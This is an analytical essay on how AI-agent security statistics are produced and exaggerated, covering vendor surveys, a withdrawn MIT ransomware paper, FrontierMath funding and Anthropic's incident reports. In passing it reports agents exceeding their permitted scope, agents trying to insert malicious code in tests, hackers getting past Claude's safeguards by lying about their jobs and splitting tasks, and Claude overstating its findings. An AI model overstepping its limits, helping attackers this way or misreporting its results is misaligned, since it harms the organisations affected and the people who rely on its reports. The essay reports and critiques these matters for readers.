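### From answers to headlines

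Several published figures overstate what respondents reported. In the Aembit survey, 32% said they could distinguish agents' actions from people's "very clearly". Baron counted everyone else in the 68%, which would include people who gave a middling answer and perhaps some of the 18% whose organisations use no agents. The announcement then omitted the word "very". In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action to its context or to whoever started it.

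The first finding in SailPoint's announcement was that 96% of technology professionals see AI agents as a growing security risk. In the full report, *AI agents*, 66% said yes when asked whether agents are a growing risk, and 30% chose "No, but they will be in the future". SailPoint added the two groups together to get the 96%.

Kliger said that scope violations, in which an agent exceeds its intended permissions, "are routine for 9 in 10 organizations". This seems to be based on only 8% of respondents saying their agents never did it. But 53% said it happened "occasionally or sometimes", which is hardly routine, and the remaining 39% gave another answer.

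The Alliance announced Token's 82% as the share of organisations that "have" unknown agents. But respondents had said that they discovered such agents during the past year, and a security team knows about an agent once it has discovered it. The result suggests that there are more to find, but it doesn't show how many agents are currently unknown.

Simko also wrote that one in three enterprises reports financial losses from agent incidents. The underlying figure is 35%, but it covers only organisations that had an incident. Since 65% of respondents reported an incident, about 23% of all respondents (0.35 × 0.65) reported losses.

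Strata's 84% measures opinion. Shostack (2011), in *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys*, separated questions about what people know from questions about what they think. A security manager may know whether the company had an incident last year, but can only guess whether it would pass an audit it hasn't taken.

### Why 65% and 47% differ

The Token and Zenity surveys both asked about incidents in the previous 12 months, yet the results are 18 points apart. For a random sample of n people, of whom a share p give some answer, the usual 95% margin of error is

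1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Token's margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35/418), or 4.6 points, and Zenity's is the same. The margin on the difference between them is about 6.5 points. If both samples had been random, an 18-point gap would almost never arise by chance, so something else must differ between the surveys.

The wording is one possible explanation for the difference between the two figures. Simko describes Token's figure as covering a security incident that involved "an AI agent or autonomous workflow", while the Alliance describes Zenity's as covering incidents that involved an AI agent. Companies have used automated workflows for decades, so a respondent to Token's survey could reasonably have counted a failure in a workflow that contained no AI.

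The survey dates may also explain part of the gap. Zenity's respondents answered two to four months before Token's, and companies were adopting agents quickly. But growth alone could raise the rate from 47% to 65% only if at least a third of the organisations without an incident had their first one in those few months. That is more than twice the pace Zenity's figure implies.

Recruitment could matter as much as either. Suppose the true rate were 48% and people whose organisations had an incident were twice as likely to answer the survey. The survey would then collect 96 answers from affected organisations for every 52 from the others, an observed rate of 65%. If affected people were three times as likely to answer, a true rate of only 38% would produce the same result.

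The seriousness of the incidents is even less clear. About 272 respondents to Token's survey reported an incident, and according to the Alliance, none reported one with "zero material business impact". If 2% of incidents were harmless, the chance of finding no harmless ones in 272 would be about 0.4%. Respondents may have counted only events that did damage, but the list of impacts in Simko's post includes "incorrect or unintended actions" in business processes, which would cover nearly anything an agent does wrong.

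A later survey, which Enterprise Management Associates ran for the vendor Cequence Security, separated misbehaviour from harm. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reported that 65% of the 202 respondents said agents had acted outside their intended scope, but only 29% reported a measurable impact on the organisation. The survey also found that 35.6% had caught a near miss before it did material harm. The earlier survey's 65% counts incidents, while this one counts agents acting out of scope, so the two figures measure different things even though they seem to confirm each other.

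### SailPoint's 80%

SailPoint's 80% figure is also about unintended actions, and SailPoint calculated it by subtraction. It asked respondents what actions their company's agents had performed beyond their intended scope and gave them a list of answers. Twenty percent chose the statement that their agents had never performed an unintended action, and SailPoint concluded that "deductively" the other 80% had seen one.

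The list mixed serious failures with trivial ones. 33% said an agent had accessed inappropriate data, and 26% said one had "utilized the internet". The question covered events from any year and had no "I don't know" option, though SailPoint offered one on several other questions. Only 82% of respondents said their companies used agents. If the question went only to those people, as seems likely, the share of all surveyed companies reporting any of these actions is nearer 66%.

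SailPoint used stronger words in its announcement than in its survey question. Respondents could tick "accessed unintended systems", but in the announcement SailPoint called the systems unauthorised. Another option was "revealed access credentials", which 23% ticked. SailPoint reported this as agents having "been tricked into revealing access credentials", although an agent can reveal credentials without being tricked.

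Even a real scope violation can be minor. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) gives the example of an agent that should only suggest suppliers but emails one of them to ask for a quote. Few people would call that a security incident, though the company would want to know about it and the same weakness could cause something worse.

### Why surveys can overcount

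Surveys tend to overcount uncommon events even when nearly everyone answers accurately. The observed rate depends on two kinds of error:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Sensitivity is the share of affected organisations that report their incident. The false positive rate is the share of unaffected organisations that report one anyway, perhaps because the respondent misremembered, misunderstood the question or counted something that doesn't qualify.

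Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of organisations have had an agent incident, that 95% of those report one, and that 10% of the unaffected organisations wrongly report one too. Correct reports would then come from 4.75% of all organisations (0.05 × 0.95) and false reports from 9.5% (0.95 × 0.10). The survey would show an incident rate of 14.25%, nearly three times the true rate, and two thirds of the reported incidents would be false. Missed incidents can't offset the false reports, because only 5% of organisations had an incident to miss.

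Researchers who study gun use have argued about this effect for decades. Survey estimates of how often American civilians use guns in self-defence range from 108,000 to 2.5 million times a year. *Defensive Gun Uses* explains that a small proportion of false reports can produce a large overestimate even if everyone who really used a gun hides it. The Harvard Injury Control Research Center's *Gun Threats and Self-Defense Gun Use* rejects the claim of many millions of uses for this reason, citing work by David Hemenway. Kleck and Gertz (1997), whose survey Hemenway had criticised, replied that he had no credible evidence of a large false positive problem in it. They had a point about the burden of proof, since the formula can't establish how many reports were false.

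The same caution applies to agents, because the effect shrinks as an event becomes more common. With the invented error rates above, an observed rate of 65% would imply a true rate of about 65%. For a true rate of 20% to produce a survey result of 65%, more than half of the unaffected organisations would have to report an incident. Careless answers are unlikely to produce that many false reports, so a sceptic has to argue that the survey defined incidents very loosely, that affected people were much more likely to respond, or both.

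False positives matter much more for the rarer and worse outcomes. SailPoint's 16% for agents that "ordered something" is close to the 14.25% in the example, and a reader cannot tell how much of it is error.

### Estimates of losses

*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011), by two Microsoft researchers, found that one or two people's answers can account for most of a survey's estimate of what cybercrime costs a country.

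Losses are very uneven, and scaling a survey up to a whole population magnifies each answer. In a survey of 1,000 people representing a population of 200 million, every dollar a respondent claims to have lost adds $200,000 to the national estimate. One unverified claim of $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion. Errors don't cancel out, because respondents can't report a loss below zero but can exaggerate without limit.

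In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission surveyed nearly 5,000 people about identity theft and discarded two answers that looked wrong. Including them would have raised the estimated losses from $15.6 billion to about $52 billion. In their slides, Florêncio and Herley calculated that each of these two respondents would have counted about 6,000 times as much as an average one.

They recommended ignoring any loss estimate that doesn't give the median alongside the mean. If the mean is several times larger, a few respondents account for most of the total. They also recommended disregarding surveys that don't disclose their methods.

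The first of these criticisms mostly doesn't apply to the vendor surveys about agents, because they count organisations instead of adding up dollars. One respondent who lies about having an incident changes Token's figure by less than a quarter of a percentage point. But multiplying Token's 35% by an average loss to estimate the national cost of agent incidents would reintroduce the problem.

Florêncio and Herley's warnings about recruitment apply more directly. They showed that when an event is rare and its victims are five times as likely as other people to respond, a survey overstates the rate about fivefold. They thought something like this had happened in a 2007 phishing survey by the research firm Gartner, whose victim rate was ten times as high as estimates made without surveys.

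### The case for these surveys

The Alliance discloses more than many publishers of vendor research. It names the sponsor and says that the sponsor paid and helped with the questions. Baron's report for Aembit also includes a section of full results. SailPoint printed its questions alongside the answers, which is the only reason readers can see that 30% said "no".

Some results are also awkward for the sponsors. In Token's survey, 66% said they had clear guardrails on what agents may do, and only 13% let their agents run fully autonomously. Asked what would most help them use more agents safely, 52% of Aembit's respondents picked real-time visibility into agents' actions, and 45% picked the clearer separation of identities that Aembit was promoting.

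Few organisations other than security vendors survey people about AI agent incidents, so practitioners who ignored vendor-funded research would have very little to read on the subject. The technology news site VentureBeat ran a survey on agent security in June 2026, but only 107 responses qualified, which would give a margin of error of more than nine percentage points even if the sample were random. Governments are slow to add questions about new technology to their surveys.

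Agents do cause real incidents, such as the one that affected Hugging Face in July. ICAEW (2026), a professional body for accountants, noted that the UK AI Security Institute had seen agents take harmful actions in tests, including attempts to insert malicious code into an open software project. So it would be a mistake to treat the vendors' figures as inventions, though it is uncertain how common such incidents are and how much damage they do.

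### Other evidence on incident rates

The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) provides a rough comparison. It collected data between August and December 2025, overlapping with Zenity's fieldwork, and found that 43% of businesses had experienced a cyber breach or attack of any kind, according to ICAEW's *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack, confirms UK survey* (2026). ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'* reported that phishing affected 38% of businesses and ransomware only 1%. Token's figure for incidents involving agents is about 50% higher than the British figure for all cyber breaches and attacks.

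The two surveys don't strictly contradict each other. Most British businesses are small and many have no agents, while the Alliance surveyed IT and security professionals, who tend to work at larger organisations. A business might also leave an agent's damaging mistake out of a survey about attacks, because the agent didn't attack anybody. *UK cyber survey criticised over AI threat blindness* (Salivio, 2026) reports that security specialists questioned whether the government's approach matches the scale of AI threats. Some of them presumably sell protection against those threats, but the criticism could still be right.

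Unlike the vendors' surveys, the official survey has an outside check. In March 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, which regulates British official statistics, published *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026), which examines whether the survey meets the regulator's standards.

Breach investigations avoid the problem of unverified answers because they start from known cases. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reported that 31% of breaches in its 2025 data began with attackers exploiting a vulnerability, the first time in 19 years that this method had overtaken stolen credentials. The figure is about software flaws, as the law firm Mintz's *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) makes clear, and it includes attacks in which AI played no part.

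But Verizon's announcement placed the 31% "in an AI world", and Reuters' *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026) went further by presenting a figure about software flaws as one about AI. A reader could easily take it as support for the vendors' surveys, although the figure doesn't measure how many organisations have had trouble with an agent.

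Incident databases collect reported cases, so they can show that a type of failure happens and how it happened, but not how often. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many organisations use agents and how many don't report their incidents. Vendors run some of these databases. PointGuard AI, for example, sells AI security and runs a tracker of AI security incidents.

None of these sources gives an independent estimate of how often agents cause harm. The surveys make it likely that a large share of organisations using agents have seen one misbehave. The 29% in the Cequence survey is probably a better starting point than Token's 65% for estimating the share that suffered real damage, because that survey separates harm from misbehaviour. But it is also a vendor's survey, and it covered only 202 people.

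### How the press reported Token's figure

Token's 65% figure spread widely after April 21, and some outlets described its origin accurately. In *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds*, Salivio (2026) reported in SecurityBrief UK that Token had commissioned the survey, and included the number of respondents and a description of what Token sells. The financial technology site The Paypers also reported the sample size and that Token had commissioned the survey.

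Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* kept Token's name but changed its role, describing the research as "conducted alongside Token Security". The headline also attributed the incidents to agents, although respondents had reported incidents that involved an agent or a workflow. An employee giving an agent the wrong file might better explain some of them.

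SC Media's *Cyberattacks increasingly caused by unchecked AI agents* then summarised Infosecurity's article. In the summary, Token became one of two organisations that had "conducted" the research, with no sign that one had paid the other. The headline changed the incidents to cyberattacks, although many may have been accidents. It also added the word "increasingly", although a single survey can't show a trend.

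Other vendors reused the 65% figure. Kiteworks' *AI Agent Incidents* reported that 65% of organisations had had incidents "caused by AI agents", and credited the research to the Alliance and Token. PointGuard AI's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* opened by crediting the Alliance alone, then pointed readers to PointGuard's own incident tracker. The summary in BriefGlance's *AI Agent 'Retirement Debt' Threatens Enterprise Security, CSA Survey Finds* also called the research an Alliance survey.

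The sponsors encouraged some of this blurring. Token Security's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), on the company's site, presents the work as a Token report "together with Cloud Security Alliance", and Zenity calls its survey a publication by the Alliance "in partnership with" Zenity. Baron also joined Token's chief executive for a webinar about the results, which Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) summarised under a title that generalises from 418 respondents to all enterprises.

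Coverage of the survey usually named Token but often left out that Token had paid for it. Reports mentioned even less often that Token had helped write the questions, which is the detail that matters most for judging the figure. SecurityBrief omitted it too, though it had been careful about the rest.

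## The withdrawn MIT paper that tied 80% of ransomware to AI

A vendor can also publish research with a university, whose name makes a figure look more authoritative than a survey would. In April 2025, two researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two employees of Safe Security, which sells software for measuring cyber risk, released a working paper on ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) was subtitled "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". MIT Sloan withdrew it about seven months later, after security researchers complained that there was almost no evidence for the 80% figure.

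The paper made a strong claim about criminals' use of AI agents. Siegel and colleagues wrote that AI was automating entire attacks "with minimal human intervention" and adapting to weaknesses as it found them.

### How ten groups became 80% of ransomware

Siegel and colleagues reported that groups using AI carried out 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks, or 80.83%. They didn't explain where the two totals came from, but the numbers in their tables add up exactly to both. The 2,811 is the 2024 total for ten ransomware groups, and the 2,272 is the total for eight of those ten.

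| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Source the paper gives for the group's AI use |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Play | 340 | None (not counted as AI-enabled) |
| Akira | 314 | Article predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| Medusa | 199 | None (not counted as AI-enabled) |
| Black Basta | 189 | US government advisory |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | US government advisory |
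| Cactus | 93 | Security vendor's account of stopping an attack |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security vendor's page about one victim |
| FunkSec | 74 | Security vendor's research on FunkSec and AI |

The 80% is a share of the attacks by ten groups, and many other groups were active. *AI in Ransomware*, a report by another security vendor, Black Kite, counted more than 6,000 publicly disclosed victims between April 2024 and March 2025. If the total for 2024 was about that high, the eight groups would account for roughly 38% of attacks, and AI may not have played a part in all of those. This estimate is rough because the periods differ by three months and vendors count attacks differently.

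The paper is also inconsistent. The heading of the ten-group table labels all ten "AI associated", including Play and Medusa, which would raise the figure to 100%. Elsewhere the researchers wrote that the top ten groups account for almost 80% of all ransomware attacks, a different claim with nearly the same number. The table also lists 117 RansomHub attacks in 2023, but the US government advisory that the paper cites dates the group's start to February 2024.

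### What counted as AI-driven

Siegel and colleagues decided which groups use AI, then counted every attack by those groups without examining whether AI played a part in it. They set no minimum level of AI use, so if a gang had once asked a chatbot to correct the spelling in a ransom note, all its attacks that year could have counted. In the summary they wrote that AI "drives" these attacks, though in the body of the paper they attributed them to "threat actors utilizing AI", which is fairly accurate.

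The evidence that these groups used AI at all is thin. The researchers cited the four government advisories to label groups that made up 75% of the supposedly AI-enabled attacks. Such advisories explain how a group breaks into networks and how to keep it out, and the researchers quoted nothing about AI from them. Their source for Akira was a forecast for the year after the 314 attacks. FunkSec is the only one of the eight groups with a cited source whose title calls it AI-powered, and counting only FunkSec's attacks would have given a figure of 2.6%.

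Siegel and colleagues wrote that software from LockBit, the largest group, uses AI models to choose the best time to lock a victim's files, often at night, at weekends or on holidays, and that it turns off security programs without human help. But an ordinary timer can start an attack on a Saturday night, and malware could switch off antivirus programs long before modern AI. The researchers also described WannaCry, which spread through a Windows flaw in 2017, as an AI-powered attack. They seem to have treated automation in general as AI.

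Some hackers had used AI by 2024. The researchers listed 29 groups and individuals and cited reports by Microsoft and OpenAI, which had caught state-linked hackers using AI models. But those hackers mostly spy on governments and companies, and none of them is among the eight ransomware groups.

Critics singled out the paper's claim about Emotet, malware that gets into a network, spreads, and installs other programs, including the ransomware Ryuk. In a list of what AI-powered ransomware can do, Siegel and colleagues gave Emotet and Ryuk as examples of fast spreading "using AI-like features". The features they described were guessing weak passwords by trying one after another and scanning for badly configured computers, neither of which requires AI. One of the paper's sources was a US government alert from October 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

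However, Emotet isn't one of the ten groups in the table, so removing it wouldn't change the 80.83%. Including it is a sign of careless work, but the labels for LockBit and RansomHub matter far more because those two groups account for 60% of the attacks counted as AI-enabled.

### From working paper to headline

Safe Security and MIT both promoted the figure. Safe Security's *Emerging Threats in Cybersecurity* said AI was responsible for "automating over 80% of ransomware operations". It added that the company kept the attack data in Threat Center, one of its products, and ended by inviting readers to book a demonstration.

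The MIT researchers belong to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research centre that Siegel runs with Stuart Madnick. In May 2025, Madnick told the centre's members-only conference that 80% of ransomware attacks were now AI-driven, according to the centre's summary of the event, *AI and Cybersecurity*. Vidit Baxi, who co-founded Safe Security and co-wrote the paper, spoke on a panel that Siegel moderated. The centre's *Newsletter #59* (2025) then announced that the researchers "were able to determine" the figure.

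MIT Sloan's website also ran an article titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. The trade press covered the story in September. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) wrote in SecureWorld that AI had powered more than 2,272 attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". In *Artificial intelligence used in 80% of ransomware attacks*, Rosenquist (2025) argued that criminals had adopted AI faster than the security industry predicted.

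TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* implied that somebody had checked the remaining attacks and found no AI in them, but these were just the attacks by Play and Medusa. Outlets had exaggerated Token's survey by rewording it, but this paper's title was already exaggerated, so they had little to add.

Some security experts saw ransomware differently at the time. Black Kite called AI "a distraction" for gangs that were doing well with ready-made kits costing as little as $500. Black Kite is a security vendor, and fear of AI would probably help its sales too, so its view carries more weight than a vendor's usually would. *Beyond the Hype*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly judged that AI was "not (yet) fundamentally reinventing cybercrime". AI agents have become much more capable since 2024, so neither source is a good guide to ransomware now, but the 80%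 figure also describes 2024.

### Criticism and withdrawal

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher who monitors many ransomware groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" on Mastodon and complained that it gave no evidence for describing almost every major group as using AI, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* adds that he thought the paper resembled marketing more than science. Marcus Hutchins, who became famous for stopping WannaCry, said he laughed at the title and then laughed harder at the methodology.

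Beaumont was right about the evidence. The objection that Emotet "hasn't existed for many years" was slightly exaggerated, because its operators were still running campaigns in early 2023. Beaumont also said the claims about the groups were untrue, which is harder to establish. Even an expert can't see everything gang members do on their computers, and some members had probably tried a chatbot by 2024. But Siegel and colleagues were responsible for supporting their claim.

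MIT Sloan took the paper down around the start of November 2025 and posted a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel told reporters that a new version was coming as fast as possible. He said the main points were that the use of AI in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare now. The second point is hard to reconcile with the paper's title, which presents a measurement.

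MIT Sloan also removed the figure from its article, by Church, and retitled it *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*. Six months later, in May 2026, the editor's note on the article still said the paper was being updated, and no revised version seems to have appeared.

Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #61* (2025) covered the quarter in which the paper was withdrawn but mentioned neither the paper nor a revision. It did report another study, in which Madnick and Angelica Marotta analysed more than 70 documented AI-related cyber incidents from 2023 to 2025. Although the two studies had different purposes, those incidents are better evidence of how criminals use AI than the withdrawn paper's 2,272 attacks, which nobody had checked for AI use.

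Practitioners can still find the 80% figure online. Safe Security's page about the research doesn't mention the withdrawal. *The AI Paradox* (2025), a blog post by the technology company Expedient, attributes 80% of ransomware attacks to AI, citing "a recent MIT Sloan analysis". The post is dated November 6, after the withdrawal, but its web address contains the date October 28, so Expedient may have written it before the criticism spread.

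### What the paper disclosed

The title page listed Baxi's and Sharavanan Raajah's jobs at Safe Security, so careful readers could tell that a vendor was involved. But the paper had no statement about funding or conflicts of interest. It also recommended using AI to measure cyber risk, which is what Safe Security sells, and cited a post on the company's own blog in support.

The paper also did not mention that Siegel had a role at Safe Security. Beaumont pointed out advisory board seats linking MIT to the company, and Safe Security's *Technical Advisory Board* lists Siegel as a member. That is a much weaker tie than a seat on the board of directors. Because the list is undated, it isn't proof that Siegel was an adviser when the paper came out, and it doesn't include pay or shares. The paper should still have disclosed the role, because it connected the paper's most senior academic to the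 company whose employees were co-authors.

Safe Security also benefits from MIT's reputation. Its *Business operations and technology leader Suja Chandrasekaran joins SAFE’s Board of Advisors* advertised algorithms "co-developed with MIT".

According to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Join Us*, the centre's research is "primarily funded by consortium members". A company pays $45,000 a year for ordinary membership, or $35,000 a year with a three-year commitment. An advisory member pays $120,000 a year for three years and can take part in research projects "of mutual interest". It isn't clear whether Safe Security is a member. Baxi appeared at the members-only conference, but the centre could have invited outside speakers.

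None of this proves that the company's interests caused the errors. Academics with no ties to vendors also write bad papers, and working papers often come out before peer review. But the main errors all pushed the figure up, which we would expect if the authors wanted a large number or if they believed the number was large and didn't check it.

### How funding relates to results elsewhere

We can't tell from one case how often this happens. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have compared thousands of studies with and without industry sponsors. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) covers 75 papers that made such comparisons for drugs and medical devices. It was a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence.

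Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that a treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard quality checks and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. Much of the bias may therefore come from choices that standard checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative.

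The review can't show that sponsorship caused the whole difference, because nobody assigns sponsors to studies at random. Companies may pay for trials mainly when a drug already looks promising, which would give them more successes without any bias. The size of the effect also doesn't apply to security research, where a vendor gains from finding a large danger and the research methods are very different.

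In AI, the evidence is mostly about influence. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. For 2018 to 2022, it classes 12% of industry-funded papers as highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another.

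This study didn't test whether the papers' findings favoured their funders. It also can't show that the money caused the citations, since companies may choose laboratories that were already successful, and may pay for computing power that makes better research possible. But if company funding does bias some results, those results probably reach more researchers than their number would suggest.

In their 2025 review, Bak-Coleman and colleagues use historical examples to explain how funding can influence research, but they don't measure how often it does. Their idea of industrial selection could fit the MIT case. Siegel and Zeijlemaker had published on managing cyber risk for years, so a company selling tools for it could have found them congenial partners without pressuring them.

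### FrontierMath and OpenAI's late disclosure

Hidden funding can damage trust even when the research is good. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of new, very difficult mathematics problems for AI models. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

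Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, explained that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six of those mathematicians hadn't known OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most weren't sure they would have contributed if they had known.

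OpenAI's access was a bigger problem than its money. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025), Epoch AI explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see most of the solutions. Epoch planned to hold back the solutions to 50 problems to run a fairer test. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the material, but Besiroglu described the agreement as verbal.

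There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its word. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. OpenAI had obtained its original score with a different version of o3 that used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed too, so Epoch's result doesn't show cheating. But rival companies didn't have the same access, and outsiders had to take OpenAI's score largely on trust.

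### The case for working with companies

Companies have data that outsiders lack. Ransomware victims may tell only their insurer and a security firm what happened, and AI companies hold the records of what people ask agents to do. Companies can also pay for work that universities struggle to afford, such as hiring mathematicians to write hundreds of difficult problems. If academics refused all partnerships with companies, the companies would still publish research, but with fewer outsiders involved.

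The MIT paper made little use of this advantage. Safe Security supplied the attack counts, but the researchers relied on public web pages to decide whether each group used AI, which was the most important question. If the company had private evidence, such as AI-written code from victims' computers, the researchers could have described it. They could also have published the list of attacks with the reason for each AI label. Experts like Beaumont could then have found the errors in April, before Madnick repeated the figure to the centre's members.

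## AI companies' announcements about their own models' dangers

MIT's name made Safe Security's figure more credible. An AI company's warning about its own model can be credible without a university's backing, because readers assume that the company knows the model best and wouldn't admit to a danger without good reason. Critics suspect that the reason is commercial, because they think a warning about a model also advertises it.

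The charge that AI companies exaggerate their models' dangers goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that was unusually fluent for its time. OpenAI released only a small version at first because, it said, people might use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still treat GPT-2 as the original false alarm. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain included it in an April 2026 article on why AI companies want people to fear them, which TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, summarised. Germain compared such warnings to McDonald's announcing a burger too delicious to serve ethically. But OpenAI may have been sincerely cautious about a model that turned out to be fairly harmless.

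### Anthropic's report of a spying campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reported that hackers had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A handful of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic was highly confident that the hackers belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group. They had fooled Claude by claiming to work for a security firm and by splitting the attacks into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

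In the hacking campaign that used Claude, people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic's full report estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the "tactical" work, but the company's shorter announcement left out that word and attributed 80–90% of the campaign to Claude. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, explained why the word matters. He said the hardest part was building the software that gave Claude its tasks, which people did.

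Anthropic also didn't say what it counted as "total effort" when it put the human share at 10–20%. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. That would put the human share of the time at around 4%, well below Anthropic's range. Klein's estimate that the job would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people is probably more useful to defenders than either percentage.

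Other errors made the attack sound bigger. Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, and corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. CyberScoop's reporter wrote that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, but that was roughly the number they had targeted.

Outsiders could check very little of this. Security firms that report an attack usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses or file fingerprints the attackers used, so that other organisations can search their own networks for them. Anthropic published none. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* pointed out that the security firm Volexity had included such indicators a month earlier in its report on another group that seemed to be using language models.

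Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticised the MIT paper, complained that defenders could do nothing with Anthropic's report. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know how often the model failed and people had to step in. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. This may have helped some likely targets, but everyone else had to trust Anthropic's account. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, relies on a single source for nearly every item and closely follows the wording of Anthropic's report.

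Some researchers doubted that the attack had happened as Anthropic described. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that hackers could get models to do things nobody else could. This objection is fairly weak, because Anthropic had explained that the hackers lied to the model about their jobs, which takes no rare skill.

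Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why Chinese state hackers, who have models of their own, would use an American one whose owner was likely to catch them. Saade suggested that they wanted people to notice. China's foreign ministry said that the country doesn't support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

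Anthropic also used the report to promote Claude. It asked why anyone should keep releasing models that hackers can misuse on this scale, and answered that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". It advised security teams to try AI in their work and said its own investigators had used Claude extensively. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, saw a political motive as well. He told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were playing him, and accused Anthropic of trying to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta had released open models itself, so it also had a stake in how they were regulated.

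But the report also embarrassed Anthropic. The company admitted that hackers had got past its safeguards and that Claude had often exaggerated its findings, sometimes claiming to have passwords that didn't work. A company that only wanted to impress customers would probably have left this out. The basic claim, that hackers ran much of a real attack through Claude, is therefore easier to believe than the 80–90% figure. Such reports have since become routine, and Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 covered more than 30 separately numbered groups.

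### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. The company said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

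The public could check only a small part of this. More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, according to daily.dev's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Carlini, Cheng and colleagues' technical post *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). Publishing the details would have helped attackers, so for many of the flaws Anthropic instead released a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a description of the flaw. When Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. Until then, the code doesn't show whether the flaw is real or serious.

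In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie compared Anthropic's Mythos announcement to a highlight reel. They wanted to know how often the model reported flaws that weren't there. A model that reports only real flaws saves its users a great deal of work, but if it also reports thousands of false alarms, experts still have to sort through them. Anthropic had said that security contractors agreed with 89% of the model's severity ratings, but that figure covered only about 200 findings. Schneier and Lie still saw Anthropic's decision to hold the model back as a sign that the company was serious.

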